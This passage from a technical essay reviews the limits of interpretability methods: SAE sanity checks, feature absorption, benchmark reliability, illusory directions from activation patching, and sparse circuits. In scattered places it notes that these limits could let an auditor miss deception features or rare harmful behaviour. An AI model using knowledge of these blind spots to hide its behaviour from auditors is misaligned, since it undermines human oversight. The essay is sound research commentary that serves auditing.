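- If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always has to guess between two. The loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Training therefore favors the neuron with two meanings. Bricken and colleagues concluded that no change of architecture would produce a fully monosemantic language model. One toy calculation can't prove such a general claim, but their failed experiments also support it.

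The narrower lesson Barez and colleagues draw from SoLU is that training may still favor superposition after a constraint on one part of the network. They take this as a reason to constrain the weights throughout the network instead. Bricken and colleagues left the model unchanged and trained sparse autoencoders on its activations. The autoencoders minimize squared error, and a unit with several meanings may not have the same advantage under that objective as in the model's own training.

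## Sparse autoencoder features that random baselines nearly match

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) soon became a popular way to find readable units, partly because researchers can train one on any existing model. Many entries in an SAE's dictionary look meaningful, and together they can reproduce a model's activations closely. But dictionaries that are partly random score nearly as well on several of the usual tests, so good scores are weak evidence that the entries are features the model uses.

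### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes one activation vector x, such as the residual stream after a certain layer. Its encoder computes an activation z for every dictionary entry by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in x and applying a function that sets most of the results to zero. Its decoder stores one direction d for each entry and rebuilds the vector as a sum:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b

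where b is a learned constant vector. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to minimize the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes activations, which pushes most of them to zero. λ sets the strength of this penalty. Some designs limit the number of active entries more directly. TopK keeps the k largest activations for each input, BatchTopK applies a similar limit across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each entry.

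In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs of a typical size on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Each SAE had 73,728 entries to represent a vector of 2,304 numbers, with about 160 active at a time in the main comparison.

Researchers often call an SAE's dictionary entries features, which assumes that they match the model's own features. The training loss doesn't guarantee a match, because it rewards only accuracy and sparsity, and a dictionary might achieve both with other directions. But if the superposition hypothesis is right, each activation vector is a sum of a few feature directions, and an SAE should do best by learning those directions, since it has to represent the same vector as a sum of a few entries. Readable entries seemed to confirm that SAEs had learned them.

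### A test with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and formed each activation vector by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. Then they trained four SAE designs, giving each the correct dictionary size and average number of active entries. They counted a feature as recovered if the SAE's dictionary had an entry with nearly the same direction, meaning a cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 is the same direction and 0 is perpendicular).

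In the easier setting, where all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. The other three designs explained about 67 percent of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, found 3 of 3,200.

The harder setting varied how often features appeared, because features in real models also seem to vary widely in frequency. The most common appeared in about one input in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the others 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common. Missing a rare feature adds little to the average error, so training does little to correct the omission. This makes it harder for an auditor to find something a model seldom does.

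Explaining more than 71 percent of the variance doesn't guarantee that an SAE finds the right directions. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, Korznikov and colleagues found that BatchTopK explained 80 to 89 percent of the variance, depending on how many entries could be active, but the average similarity between a true feature and its closest entry was only 0.32 to 0.49. TopK again did better, with similarities of 0.64 to 0.83. On a real model, an auditor can't check whether good reconstruction came with good recovery of the true features.

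### Dictionaries that are partly random

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with three versions in which some parts stayed at or near random values:

- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change. Training can only change when the SAE uses each one.
- The frozen encoder has random weights, so chance largely determines which inputs activate an entry. Training can change the thresholds and the decoder.
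- The soft-frozen decoder can change its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

They scored each version on four measures. Explained variance measures how well the autoencoder reconstructs the model's activations. For interpretability, language models labeled 200 entries and tested the labels. Probing picks the single entry that best indicates a concept, such as a text's language, and measures how accurately that entry classifies new texts. The editing test uses the entries to change one fact, for instance making the model place Paris in Japan, and checks that other facts about Paris stay the same.

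The best baseline scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for the trained SAE. The results for the other measures, for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, were:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

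The trained SAE scored 0.72 on both probing and editing. The headline comparison uses the best baseline for each measure, which scored 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on editing, but no single baseline achieved both scores. The frozen decoder nearly matched the trained SAE on probing but did much worse on editing.

A probing test is easy to pass by chance because it picks the best match among 73,728 entries, and a few of those will correlate with almost any concept.

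The editing score has a different weakness. It averages whether the target fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. In Llama-3-8B, one frozen decoder that explained none of the variance scored 0.485 and the trained SAE scored 0.527, so the near match means very little. Layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B is more informative because the trained SAE scored well above 0.5. There, the frozen decoder achieved about a quarter of the trained SAE's margin above 0.5, the frozen encoder about two thirds, and the soft-frozen decoder all of it.

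### What the baselines still learn

Defenders of SAEs can point out that every baseline learns something, especially the soft-frozen decoder, which came closest to matching SAEs overall. Korznikov and colleagues calculate a chance below 1 in 10³¹⁵ that any of this decoder's starting directions is close enough to reach a given feature. They infer that the baseline can't be finding the model's features.

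But a direction can capture much of a feature without coming that close to it. If a feature is perpendicular to an entry's starting point, the entry can have a similarity of 0.8 with the starting point and 0.6 with the feature, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so an entry that reached 0.6 would have learned a lot. The baseline's success is therefore weaker evidence against SAEs than the calculation implies.

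A stricter limit of 0.95 allows a similarity of at most 0.31 with such a feature. Under that limit, the probing score fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. The scores depend little on how far the directions can move, so a high score can't show that an SAE's directions are right, even if the baseline has learned something.

Trained SAEs usually do score higher than the baselines, so training clearly adds something. Across both models and three layers, they did significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With three training runs per version, the tests could easily have missed some real differences. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. However, an auditor usually relies on a few particular features, and a better average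 doesn't show which features to trust.

Some SAEs may also need much longer training. In one of Korznikov and colleagues' runs, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5 percent of training, when most directions had hardly moved from their starting points. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* compares dictionaries trained from different random starts. On a small transformer that does modular arithmetic, reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, but the dictionaries kept becoming more alike for over 1,000 epochs and ended 2.44 times as similar as random ones. On the language model Pythia-410M, the ratio reached 4.3 to 4.7. Longer training can thus produce dictionaries far from random, but two SAEs may also agree because the same loss function gives them the same flaw.

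### SAEs trained on random networks

SAE features might be interpretable because the input text is, regardless of what the model does with it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by fully training SAEs on untrained transformers. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some versions had the weights from before training, and others had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. As a control, they ran the trained model on random noise, so that a word had a different vector each time it appeared.

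A language model labeled 100 features from each SAE, then used each label to judge whether the highlighted tokens in a text were the right ones. For the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The test evidently detects some kind of structure, but that structure need not come from training.

The overlap doesn't appear in every case. Scores for random versions were relatively low in the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference between trained and random one-layer transformers. Heap and colleagues also discuss earlier work in which SAEs did considerably better on trained chess-playing transformers than on random ones.

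They suspect that the structure comes from the text. Most words are rare, and a random network responds to the same word in a similar way each time, which may be enough for an SAE to learn an entry for it. They measured how widely each entry's activation was spread across different tokens. Entries in random models mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens, while those in trained models covered more tokens in later layers. So trained models contain something that random ones lack, but the readability score barely reflects it. For example, an entry that responds to the word "password" can have an accurate label even if the network does nothing with passwords.

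### Entries that skip cases they should cover

An entry may track something the model uses but miss some cases of it. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found entries that activate on words beginning with a certain letter but fail to activate on a few such words for no apparent reason. They call this feature absorption and trace it to the penalty on activations.

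Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "the word *short*" as two perpendicular directions, s and t, each of length 1. The activation vector for "short" is s + t. An SAE with an entry for each direction needs both entries at activation 1, so the penalty is 2λ. If the second entry instead points along s + t, it can rebuild the vector alone with an activation of √2, and the penalty is about 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favors the one with the lower penalty. The first entry then still activates on "sun" and "silver" but no longer on "short", because "short" always comes with "starts with S". In a toy experiment with four features, an SAE recovered all of them when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only together with another.

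Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B. One entry responded to most tokens beginning with S but not to "short", although the model could spell the word and a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's activations) could detect its first letter. A separate entry for "short" supplied the first-letter information. Ablating that entry damaged the model's ability to name the first letter far more than ablating any other. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" direction from the entry, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

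They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, hundreds in all, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main entry doesn't activate at all and one other entry clearly replaces it. The experiments cover only first letters, where the right answer is easy to check. But the same sparsity penalty applies to every other concept, so an entry for deception could also miss specific kinds of deception.

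Rewording a text can also deactivate an entry. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with paraphrases. When they raised the number of active entries from 32 to 128, reconstruction improved, but the chance that a rare entry stayed active after a paraphrase fell from 0.65 to 0.50. Rare entries often barely make it into the top k, so another entry can displace them after a small change. A modified training objective raised the chance of staying active by about 9 percentage points. Some deactivations may be correct, because the entry tracked wording that the paraphrase removed.

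### What the reconstruction leaves out

Even an auditor who understood every entry would miss the residue x − x̂, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. To find out how much behavior depends on it, researchers put x̂ in place of x while the model runs and measure how much worse its predictions become. The usual score uses the model's loss, its average prediction error:

score = (loss with zeros − loss with SAE) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

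*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 16 million features, trained on GPT-4's activations, scored 98.2 percent on a measure that compares its reconstruction of the activations with replacing them with zeros. Zeroing the activations does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction can score high. When the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 percent of its compute. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* acknowledges that the SAE does not capture all of the model's behavior and that there are no good ways to check whether interpretations are valid.

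The loss can be much greater on unfamiliar inputs. *Line of Sight* (2025) reports an experiment in which SAE reconstructions replaced activations in a model that answers questions about images. Replacing only the activations for image tokens reduced accuracy only slightly, but replacing all of them reduced it to near chance, and the model stopped giving coherent answers. The likely explanation, according to the paper, is that the SAEs had trained mostly on image captions, while the test used complex multiple-choice questions. Whatever the cause, the reconstructions left out something the model needed for that task.

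*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) splits the reconstruction error into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a part that it can't. In Gemma 9B, adding either part back to the reconstruction reduced the damage to the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size, so neither is harmless noise.

High explained variance can hide large reconstruction errors. In many models, a few enormous activations put most of the variance along one direction, which an SAE can easily reproduce. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan report SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B that explain 99.96 percent of the total variance but leave 33 percent of the variance outside that direction unexplained. If the direction holds a share w of the variance and the SAE reproduces it perfectly, the unexplained fraction elsewhere is the overall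 unexplained fraction divided by 1 − w, which here makes it about 890 times as large.

The same direction can also make the wrong entries look important. Delisle and Tan ranked the entries of GPT-2 SAEs by how much ablating each one damaged the model's predictions. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart in an SAE trained from another random start, compared with about 27 of 50 entries picked at random. Each SAE had built the dominant direction from its own set of entries, whose other components canceled out. Ablating one entry breaks the cancellation and harms the model, even if the entry matches no feature in the model. Removing the direction before training and adding it back afterwards largely fixed the ranking. In affected models, the share of top entries with a counterpart rose from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent. In the models they measured, the original SAEs had left out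 a third or less of the variance outside the direction, and the fix recovered only some of it.

Lower reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that an SAE's features explain behavior better. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compares six SAEs at one point in Gemma-3 1B on three simple language tasks. Reconstruction error was almost uncorrelated with how often the features' separate effects predicted the wrong direction for their combined effect.

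### How reliable the benchmarks are

Most comparisons between SAEs rely on SAEBench, a standard collection of tests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of these tests. He repeated them on the same SAE with different random seeds, tracked the scores as SAEs trained, and, where possible, compared the scores with the ground truth on artificial activations.

Two tests failed badly, and Chanin advises against using either. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned a false association, such as that all doctors are men, and measures how much of this bias disappears when researchers ablate the entries linked to gender. Chanin built a perfect dictionary from the true features of the artificial data, and 11 of 35 trained SAEs outscored it. With 500 entries ablated, better SAEs tended to score worse (rank correlation −0.64). Targeted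 probe perturbation checks whether ablating the entries for one class harms the classifier for that class more than the classifiers for other classes. At its standard setting, its scores had no correlation with how well the dictionary matched the true features. With 500 entries ablated, SAEs scored lower on both tests as they trained.

Probing did better, with scores that rose with the quality of the dictionary. A version with 113 datasets instead of 5 was the most reliable test in the audit. But high scores are too easy to reach. With 16 entries per concept, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on single features, while the average similarity between its directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also reports similar probing accuracy for SAEs trained on 5 million and on 500 million tokens. These results fit with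 Korznikov and colleagues' finding, because a test can rank trained SAEs roughly in the right order and still give high scores to partly random ones.

The audit also estimated that two single-run scores on the original probing test must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, and two interpretability scores by about 0.016. Korznikov and colleagues found a gap of about 0.03 between trained SAEs and baselines on each measure, so the interpretability gap is probably real, while the probing gap could be noise. This comparison is rough because the audit used a different SAE, and Korznikov and colleagues averaged their probing scores over three runs.

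### Using SAEs to form hypotheses

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) offers a more modest defense, that an SAE can suggest what to investigate even if many of its features are flawed. If researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change, other methods often work better. But those methods can't list concepts nobody has thought of, whereas an SAE provides a list long enough to be useful and short enough to search.

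The first half of this argument has good support. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes tests of SAE-based classifiers under difficult conditions, such as scarce data or wrong labels. According to Chanin's summary, ordinary logistic regression on the model's activations outperformed them.

There is also some evidence that SAEs help with exploration. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares searching for texts using SAE entries with searching using OpenAI's text embeddings and a language model. The SAE scored 0.53 against 0.13 at finding responses in which a model was stuck in a repetitive loop, but 0.27 against 0.54 at finding responses in which a model tried to maintain a particular identity. An auditor might care about either kind of response and would have to test both methods to learn which finds it better.

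These uses only require an entry to track something in the text, but an auditor explaining a model's behavior needs to know whether the entry affects that behavior. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested whether entries associated with a behavior also affect it. Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 35 percent of the time. Ablating the entry with the strongest association hardly changed this, while ablating the entry ranked 23rd raised it to 40 percent. They chose this example for its contrast, but association was also a poor guide across four pairs of models and SAEs, where predictions based on it got the direction of an ablation's effect right in 17 to 35 percent of cases. Predictions from the model's gradients, which measure how its output responds to small changes in its activations, were right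 in 91 to 97 percent.

An auditor can therefore use an SAE to list features that might drive a behavior, rank them by gradients, and confirm the top ones by ablation. This works only for features the SAE contains. Each SAE design makes assumptions about how a model arranges its concepts, and the experiments in *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) show different designs recovering different concepts from the same data. If an auditor searches an SAE for a deception feature and finds none, the model may still represent deception in a form that this SAE could not recover.

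## A single direction that changes the output through an unused pathway

Researchers often test an interpretation based only on what activates a unit by changing the unit and checking whether the output changes as expected. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this test can also mislead, because changing a network's activations along one direction can alter the output exactly as if the network stored a piece of information there, even though the network normally doesn't use that direction.

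### Patching along a direction

Activation patching replaces a model's activations on one input with its activations on another, to see whether the output changes to match the other input. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If copying one layer's activations from the first run into the second changes the answer to "Paris", that layer probably carries information about the answer.

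A patch can also copy much less than a layer, namely the component of the activations along a single direction. Let v be a direction of length 1, b the activation vector on the input the model is running on, and a the vector on the other input (the source). The patched vector is

b + (v·a − v·b) v

where v·a measures how far a extends along v. Everything perpendicular to v keeps its old value.

To find a suitable v, researchers often use distributed alignment search (DAS). It starts from a random direction and adjusts it until patches along it give the output that a change in some chosen variable, such as the city, should produce. The training optimizes only the output, so it doesn't favor directions that the model itself uses.

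### The three-neuron example

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the problem using a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden neurons have the values (x, 0, x) and its output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output is 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x. The first neuron has no effect on the output because its weight is 0. The second could affect the output strongly, but its value is always 0, so x reaches the output only through the third.

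Suppose the network is running on x = 1 and the source input is 5. Patching the third neuron gives (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5, as it should. The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 mixes the two neurons that contribute nothing. The source vector (5, 0, 5) has a component of 5/√2 along v, and the original vector (1, 0, 1) has a component of 1/√2. Patching along v therefore adds 4/√2 times v, or (2, 2, 0), to the original vector. This gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1·1 = 5.

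For any input x and source input x′, the patched vector is ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x) and the output is x′, even though the third neuron still holds x. The patch works because it uses the difference between the first neuron's values on the two inputs to activate the second neuron, which is inactive on every real input.

The same thing can happen in larger networks. Makelov and colleagues call a direction causally disconnected if no change along it affects the output. They call it dormant if changes along it can affect the output but ordinary inputs produce almost no such changes. If two inputs differ by Δ along a disconnected direction, a patch along an equal mixture of that direction and a perpendicular dormant one adds Δ/2 along the dormant direction. For a mixture at angle α, the patch adds Δ · cos α · sin α. This is largest when the two parts are equal, so a search for the strongest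 effect can end up at such a mixture.

Feed-forward layers have many disconnected dimensions. In GPT-2 small, each layer has 3,072 neurons, and a matrix converts their activations into 768 numbers to add to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the activations therefore have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues argue that whenever two components communicate through the residual stream, every feed-forward layer between them probably contains a misleading direction. The layer takes the stream as input, so its disconnected dimensions vary with the information being passed, and its output weights can change the stream along whatever direction the later component uses.

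### A misleading direction in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small's name-finding task. In Wang and colleagues' circuit, the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name do so mainly by signaling whether it came first or second in the opening clause. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for this signal in the residual stream after layer 8 (counting from 0), which the signal has to pass through, and in layer 8's feed-forward layer, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little.

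Each patch came from the same sentence with the two names in the opposite order. The table shows the average share of the gap between the right and wrong names' logits that the patch removed. At 100 percent the gap is gone, and above 100 percent the wrong name has the higher logit. The number in parentheses is the share of cases in which the model then predicted the wrong name.

| What the patch replaced | Residual stream | Feed-forward layer |
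|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 140.7% (74.8%) | 46.7% (4.2%) |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% (63.1%) | 13.5% (0.2%) |
| All activations at that place | 123.6% (54.8%) | −8% (0.0%) |

Every direction in the residual stream can affect at least one later component, so "disconnected" here means the part of the stream that does not affect the three main name-copying heads.

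In the feed-forward layer, patching one direction removes nearly half the gap, but replacing all the activations, including that direction, slightly widens it. Most of the direction's effect also disappears without its disconnected part, which can't influence anything by itself. In the residual stream, all three patches have large effects. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the residual direction is faithful and the feed-forward direction is not. As further evidence for the residual direction, they found that only the heads known to send the signal made contributions to it that depended on the order of the names. It also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name-copying heads are most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 expected for random directions.

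In their most telling control, they trained a direction on the activations of a feed-forward layer of similar scale with random weights, then added the resulting change to the real layer's output. This removed even more of the logit gap than the original direction had. The success of such a direction evidently depends on the layer's position and hardly at all on what the layer has learned.

Using more dimensions didn't help. A 100-dimensional patch in the real feed-forward layer removed 62 percent of the gap. When the researchers split each direction into its connected and disconnected parts and patched all the parts separately, the figure fell to 17 percent.

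### Changing facts

A second experiment used a larger model, GPT-2 XL, and 40 pairs of facts. For each pair, the researchers trained a direction in a feed-forward layer so that patching along it would make the model give the other fact's answer, such as "Rome" for the location of the Eiffel Tower. This often worked, but the effect disappeared when they removed the direction's disconnected part or patched the whole layer instead.

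The paper connects this to ROME, a method that edits a fact by making a small change to one feed-forward layer's output weights. In layers 20 to 35, an intervention along one direction closely approximated ROME's edits. Without its disconnected part, the intervention barely made the new answer more likely. This may explain why ROME can change a fact by editing a layer that doesn't seem to store it. An edit can acceptably open a new pathway, since its purpose is to change the model, but its success doesn't show that the fact was in that layer.

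Makelov and colleagues still recommend DAS, which also found the direction they consider faithful, but they advise using it on the residual stream, where a signal can't bypass the patch. They also recommend supporting any result with evidence beyond the change in output. Besides removing the disconnected part and patching the whole component, researchers can check how much each part of the direction varies across inputs, and which components write to and read from it.

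### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, object to calling these results illusions. Their main argument is that the test of removing the disconnected part also rejects good explanations, which they demonstrate on the three-neuron network.

Changing the first neuron doesn't affect that network's output. Neither do changes along (0, −1, 2), because 2·(−1) + 1·2 = 0. The third neuron's direction, (0, 0, 1), overlaps with (0, −1, 2) and can be split into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. Patching from 5 into 1 with only the second part gives 1.8 instead of 5, a loss of 80 percent of the effect. By this test, the third neuron would be an illusion, even though it is the one that obviously carries x.

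The result depends on whether the remaining part is rescaled to length 1 before patching, as Makelov and colleagues do. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the third neuron look even worse, but the patch then gives 5 and the neuron passes. The misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes after rescaling, because its remaining part points the same way as the neuron's. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40 percent of its effect, twice as much as the good direction. The test therefore fails to pick out the right direction in this network, with or without rescaling. This network is an extreme case because it has a single output, so only one direction is left after removing everything the output ignores. GPT-2's layers have 768 such dimensions, so the test can be more informative there, but it may still give a wrong verdict.

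Wu and colleagues argue more generally that inputs cause activations to vary in many ways that later layers ignore, and that training does not penalize this variation. A direction that tracks a variable will therefore usually have a disconnected part.

Both papers also discuss a difficulty with the choice of axes. The same three activations can be measured along (1, 1, 0)/√2, (−1, 1, −2)/√6 and (−1, 1, 1)/√3. The value along the first axis is x/√2 and its output weight is √2, so this axis alone carries x to the output. The second axis is disconnected and the third is always 0. The supposedly illusory direction now has the role that the third neuron had. Wu and colleagues take this to mean that the network has more than one correct description. Makelov and colleagues answer that a similar change of axes in a real model would have to mix the activations of different components, such as a feed-forward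 layer and the residual stream, which seem to do different kinds of work. This defense is reasonable, but it means that a direction is illusory only relative to a choice of units.

Wu and colleagues also attribute the reported illusions to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. In the name experiment, the feed-forward patch changed only 4.2 percent of predictions, although GPT-2 gets 91.6 percent of these sentences right. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to find anything. They point out that the logit gap can exaggerate an effect, because a drop in the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes half the gap without changing the model's behavior. When they repeated the experiment, patches in the residual stream changed about 70 percent of predictions, and patches in the feed-forward layer changed 4 percent. An auditor who relied on changed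 predictions would not have accepted the feed-forward direction.

The average gap in the original experiment was about 3.3, so removing 46.7 percent of it is a shift of roughly 1.5, compared with 0.01 in Wu and colleagues' example. Four heads send the position signal and three do most of the reading, so a component may matter even if it can't change the prediction by itself. An auditor who counts only changed predictions could overlook several components that matter together.

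Their objection to the experiment on facts is harder to answer. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to make the model say "Rome", so it doesn't explain how the model represents cities and probably wouldn't work for other facts. The experiment shows how easily training finds an effective direction, but DAS's developers wouldn't have accepted that direction as an explanation. The name experiment doesn't have this flaw, since its test sentences used new names and a new template.

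### What is still in dispute

The two groups largely agree on the measurements in the name experiment but disagree about what a successful patch in an apparently uninvolved layer would mean. Wu and colleagues would see a well-supported case as evidence of hidden causal structure. Makelov and colleagues concede that the feed-forward layer might contain two subspaces that both carry the position signal and normally cancel out, so that patching one would reveal something real. They consider this unlikely because it would have to happen in layer after layer and random weights give the same result. The distinction hardly matters to an auditor for ordinary inputs, since the layer as a whole passes on almost nothing in either case. It would matter if an unusual input could stop the subspaces from cancelling out.

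Later work has weakened the idea that accurate patching is enough to validate an explanation. Wu and colleagues had written that a proposed account with 100 percent accuracy is a faithful explanation for the interventions tested. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) replaced DAS's linear maps with flexible nonlinear ones and reached 100 percent accuracy on the name-finding task in language models with random weights. They also proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm. Restricting the maps to linear ones prevents this, but the conclusion then depends on the assumption that the model stores information linearly.

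Patches can also activate unused pathways without any training. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that answers "class A" when the sum of three units is positive. One of the units is 0 on every natural input. Adding the average difference between the two classes to an input from class B makes the network answer A, but for one of the two B inputs, the whole sum comes from the unit that is normally 0. In an extended version of the network, the same patch has the intended effect in one context and produces a third answer in another.

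Christopher Potts coauthored both this work and the reply to Makelov and colleagues. Grant and colleagues hold that activations unlike any natural ones can be harmless or harmful, depending on the claim the researcher wants to support. In the three-neuron network, for example, (1, 0, 5) never occurs naturally either, yet patching the third neuron correctly identifies what carries x. Grant and colleagues propose an extra training term that keeps patched activations close to natural ones. On a synthetic task, it reduced the average distance between the two from 0.032 to 0.007 without lowering accuracy. They caution that this makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out.

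Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compared the effect of a learned direction with that of copying the whole activation vector at the same place. The learned direction had the larger effect at 16,489 of 18,221 places in six models with up to about a billion parameters. For one verb in a movie review, copying the whole vector moved the answer 9 percent as far as changing the entire input did, while the learned direction moved it 86 percent as far.

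The explanation is mostly geometric. For small changes, the effects of a vector's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole vector, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. Standard DAS training selects such parts because it rewards larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of the whole vector, most of the excess effect disappeared.

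At 4,300 places, the learned direction changed the output even though copying the whole vector had no detectable positive effect, which is the pattern Makelov and colleagues described. Most of these effects were small, and the median was 4 percent of the effect of changing the entire input. About three quarters of their total disappeared when the researchers held the model's attention fixed, so many of these patches work by changing what the model attends to.

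Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of patching the whole vector alongside that of any learned direction. This takes only a few extra runs of the model and would have exposed the feed-forward direction in GPT-2. But the comparison measures only the size of an effect. It would miss the misleading patch in the three-neuron network, which moves the output exactly as far as copying all three neurons. It would also flag the residual direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful, because that direction removed 140.7 percent of the gap, more than the 123.6 percent removed by the whole vector.

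Nobody yet knows whether unusual inputs can activate these unused pathways, as patches can. Tanyel and Ayvaz also raise the possibility that an edit trained to remove a harmful behavior suppresses it through a pathway the model doesn't normally use for that behavior, leaving the model's usual pathway intact.

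## Small circuits cut from weight-sparse transformers

Distributed alignment search can find misleading directions because it rewards only a change in the output. Searching for circuits by optimization can mislead in a similar way if the search rewards only small size and correct outputs. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which nearly all weights are zero, then used such a search to cut out small circuits. Some are easy to read, and the researchers used one to correctly predict a mistake the full model makes. But Jacob Drori replicated the work and found readable circuits that work differently from the model that contains them.

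### Training with few connections

In an ordinary transformer, each neuron is connected to thousands of other units. After every training step, Gao and colleagues set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually reduced the number they kept over the first half of training, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. A feature spread over many neurons needs a connection to each of them, so limiting connections discourages superposition.

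The models, most of which had eight layers, learned to predict Python code, much of it deliberately simple and repetitive. The researchers wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a program. In one, the model must close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. In another, it must decide from a file's name whether the program opens the file for reading or writing.

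Among models of the same size, those with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits but made worse predictions. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues still listed this as an unsolved problem in November 2026.

### Cutting out a circuit with a learned mask

The circuits are made of nodes, and each node is a single number in the model's activations. A node can be a neuron or a channel, which is one entry in the vector a layer reads from or adds to the residual stream. Attention heads also have query, key and value nodes. A head compares the current token's query with each earlier token's key to compute an attention weight, then copies the earlier token's value in proportion to that weight.

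To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues gave every node an adjustable number between −1 and 1. If the number is positive, the node works normally. Otherwise its activation stays fixed at its average over the training data, which is mean ablation. This on-off pattern is the mask, and it is the same for every prompt and token. The model's weights don't change. An optimizer adjusts only the mask, to minimize

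task loss + c · (number of nodes kept)

where c sets how strongly the search favors small circuits. Afterwards, the researchers adjusted the number of nodes until the circuit just reached a fixed target loss. They also rescaled and shifted the circuit's final logits, because pruned models often gave badly calibrated probabilities, and they weren't sure this step was justified in general.

At equal pretraining loss, circuits from the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits from dense models, which have no limit on how many weights can be nonzero. The circuits also passed a necessity test, since performance on the task collapsed when the researchers ablated them.

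A circuit can pass both tests without being faithful. The search doesn't select for faithfulness either, because the formula doesn't score nodes on whether they play the same role in the circuit as in the full model.

### The quote-closing circuit

In Python, a string that opens with a single quotation mark must close with one, and the same goes for double marks. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), the company's announcement of the work, describes how one model does this with five residual channels, two neurons, one query-key channel and one value channel:

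1. The opening mark's token activates one channel if the mark is single and a different channel if it is double.
2. Two neurons in the first feed-forward layer combine these channels. One detects a quotation mark of either kind, and the other indicates which kind it is.
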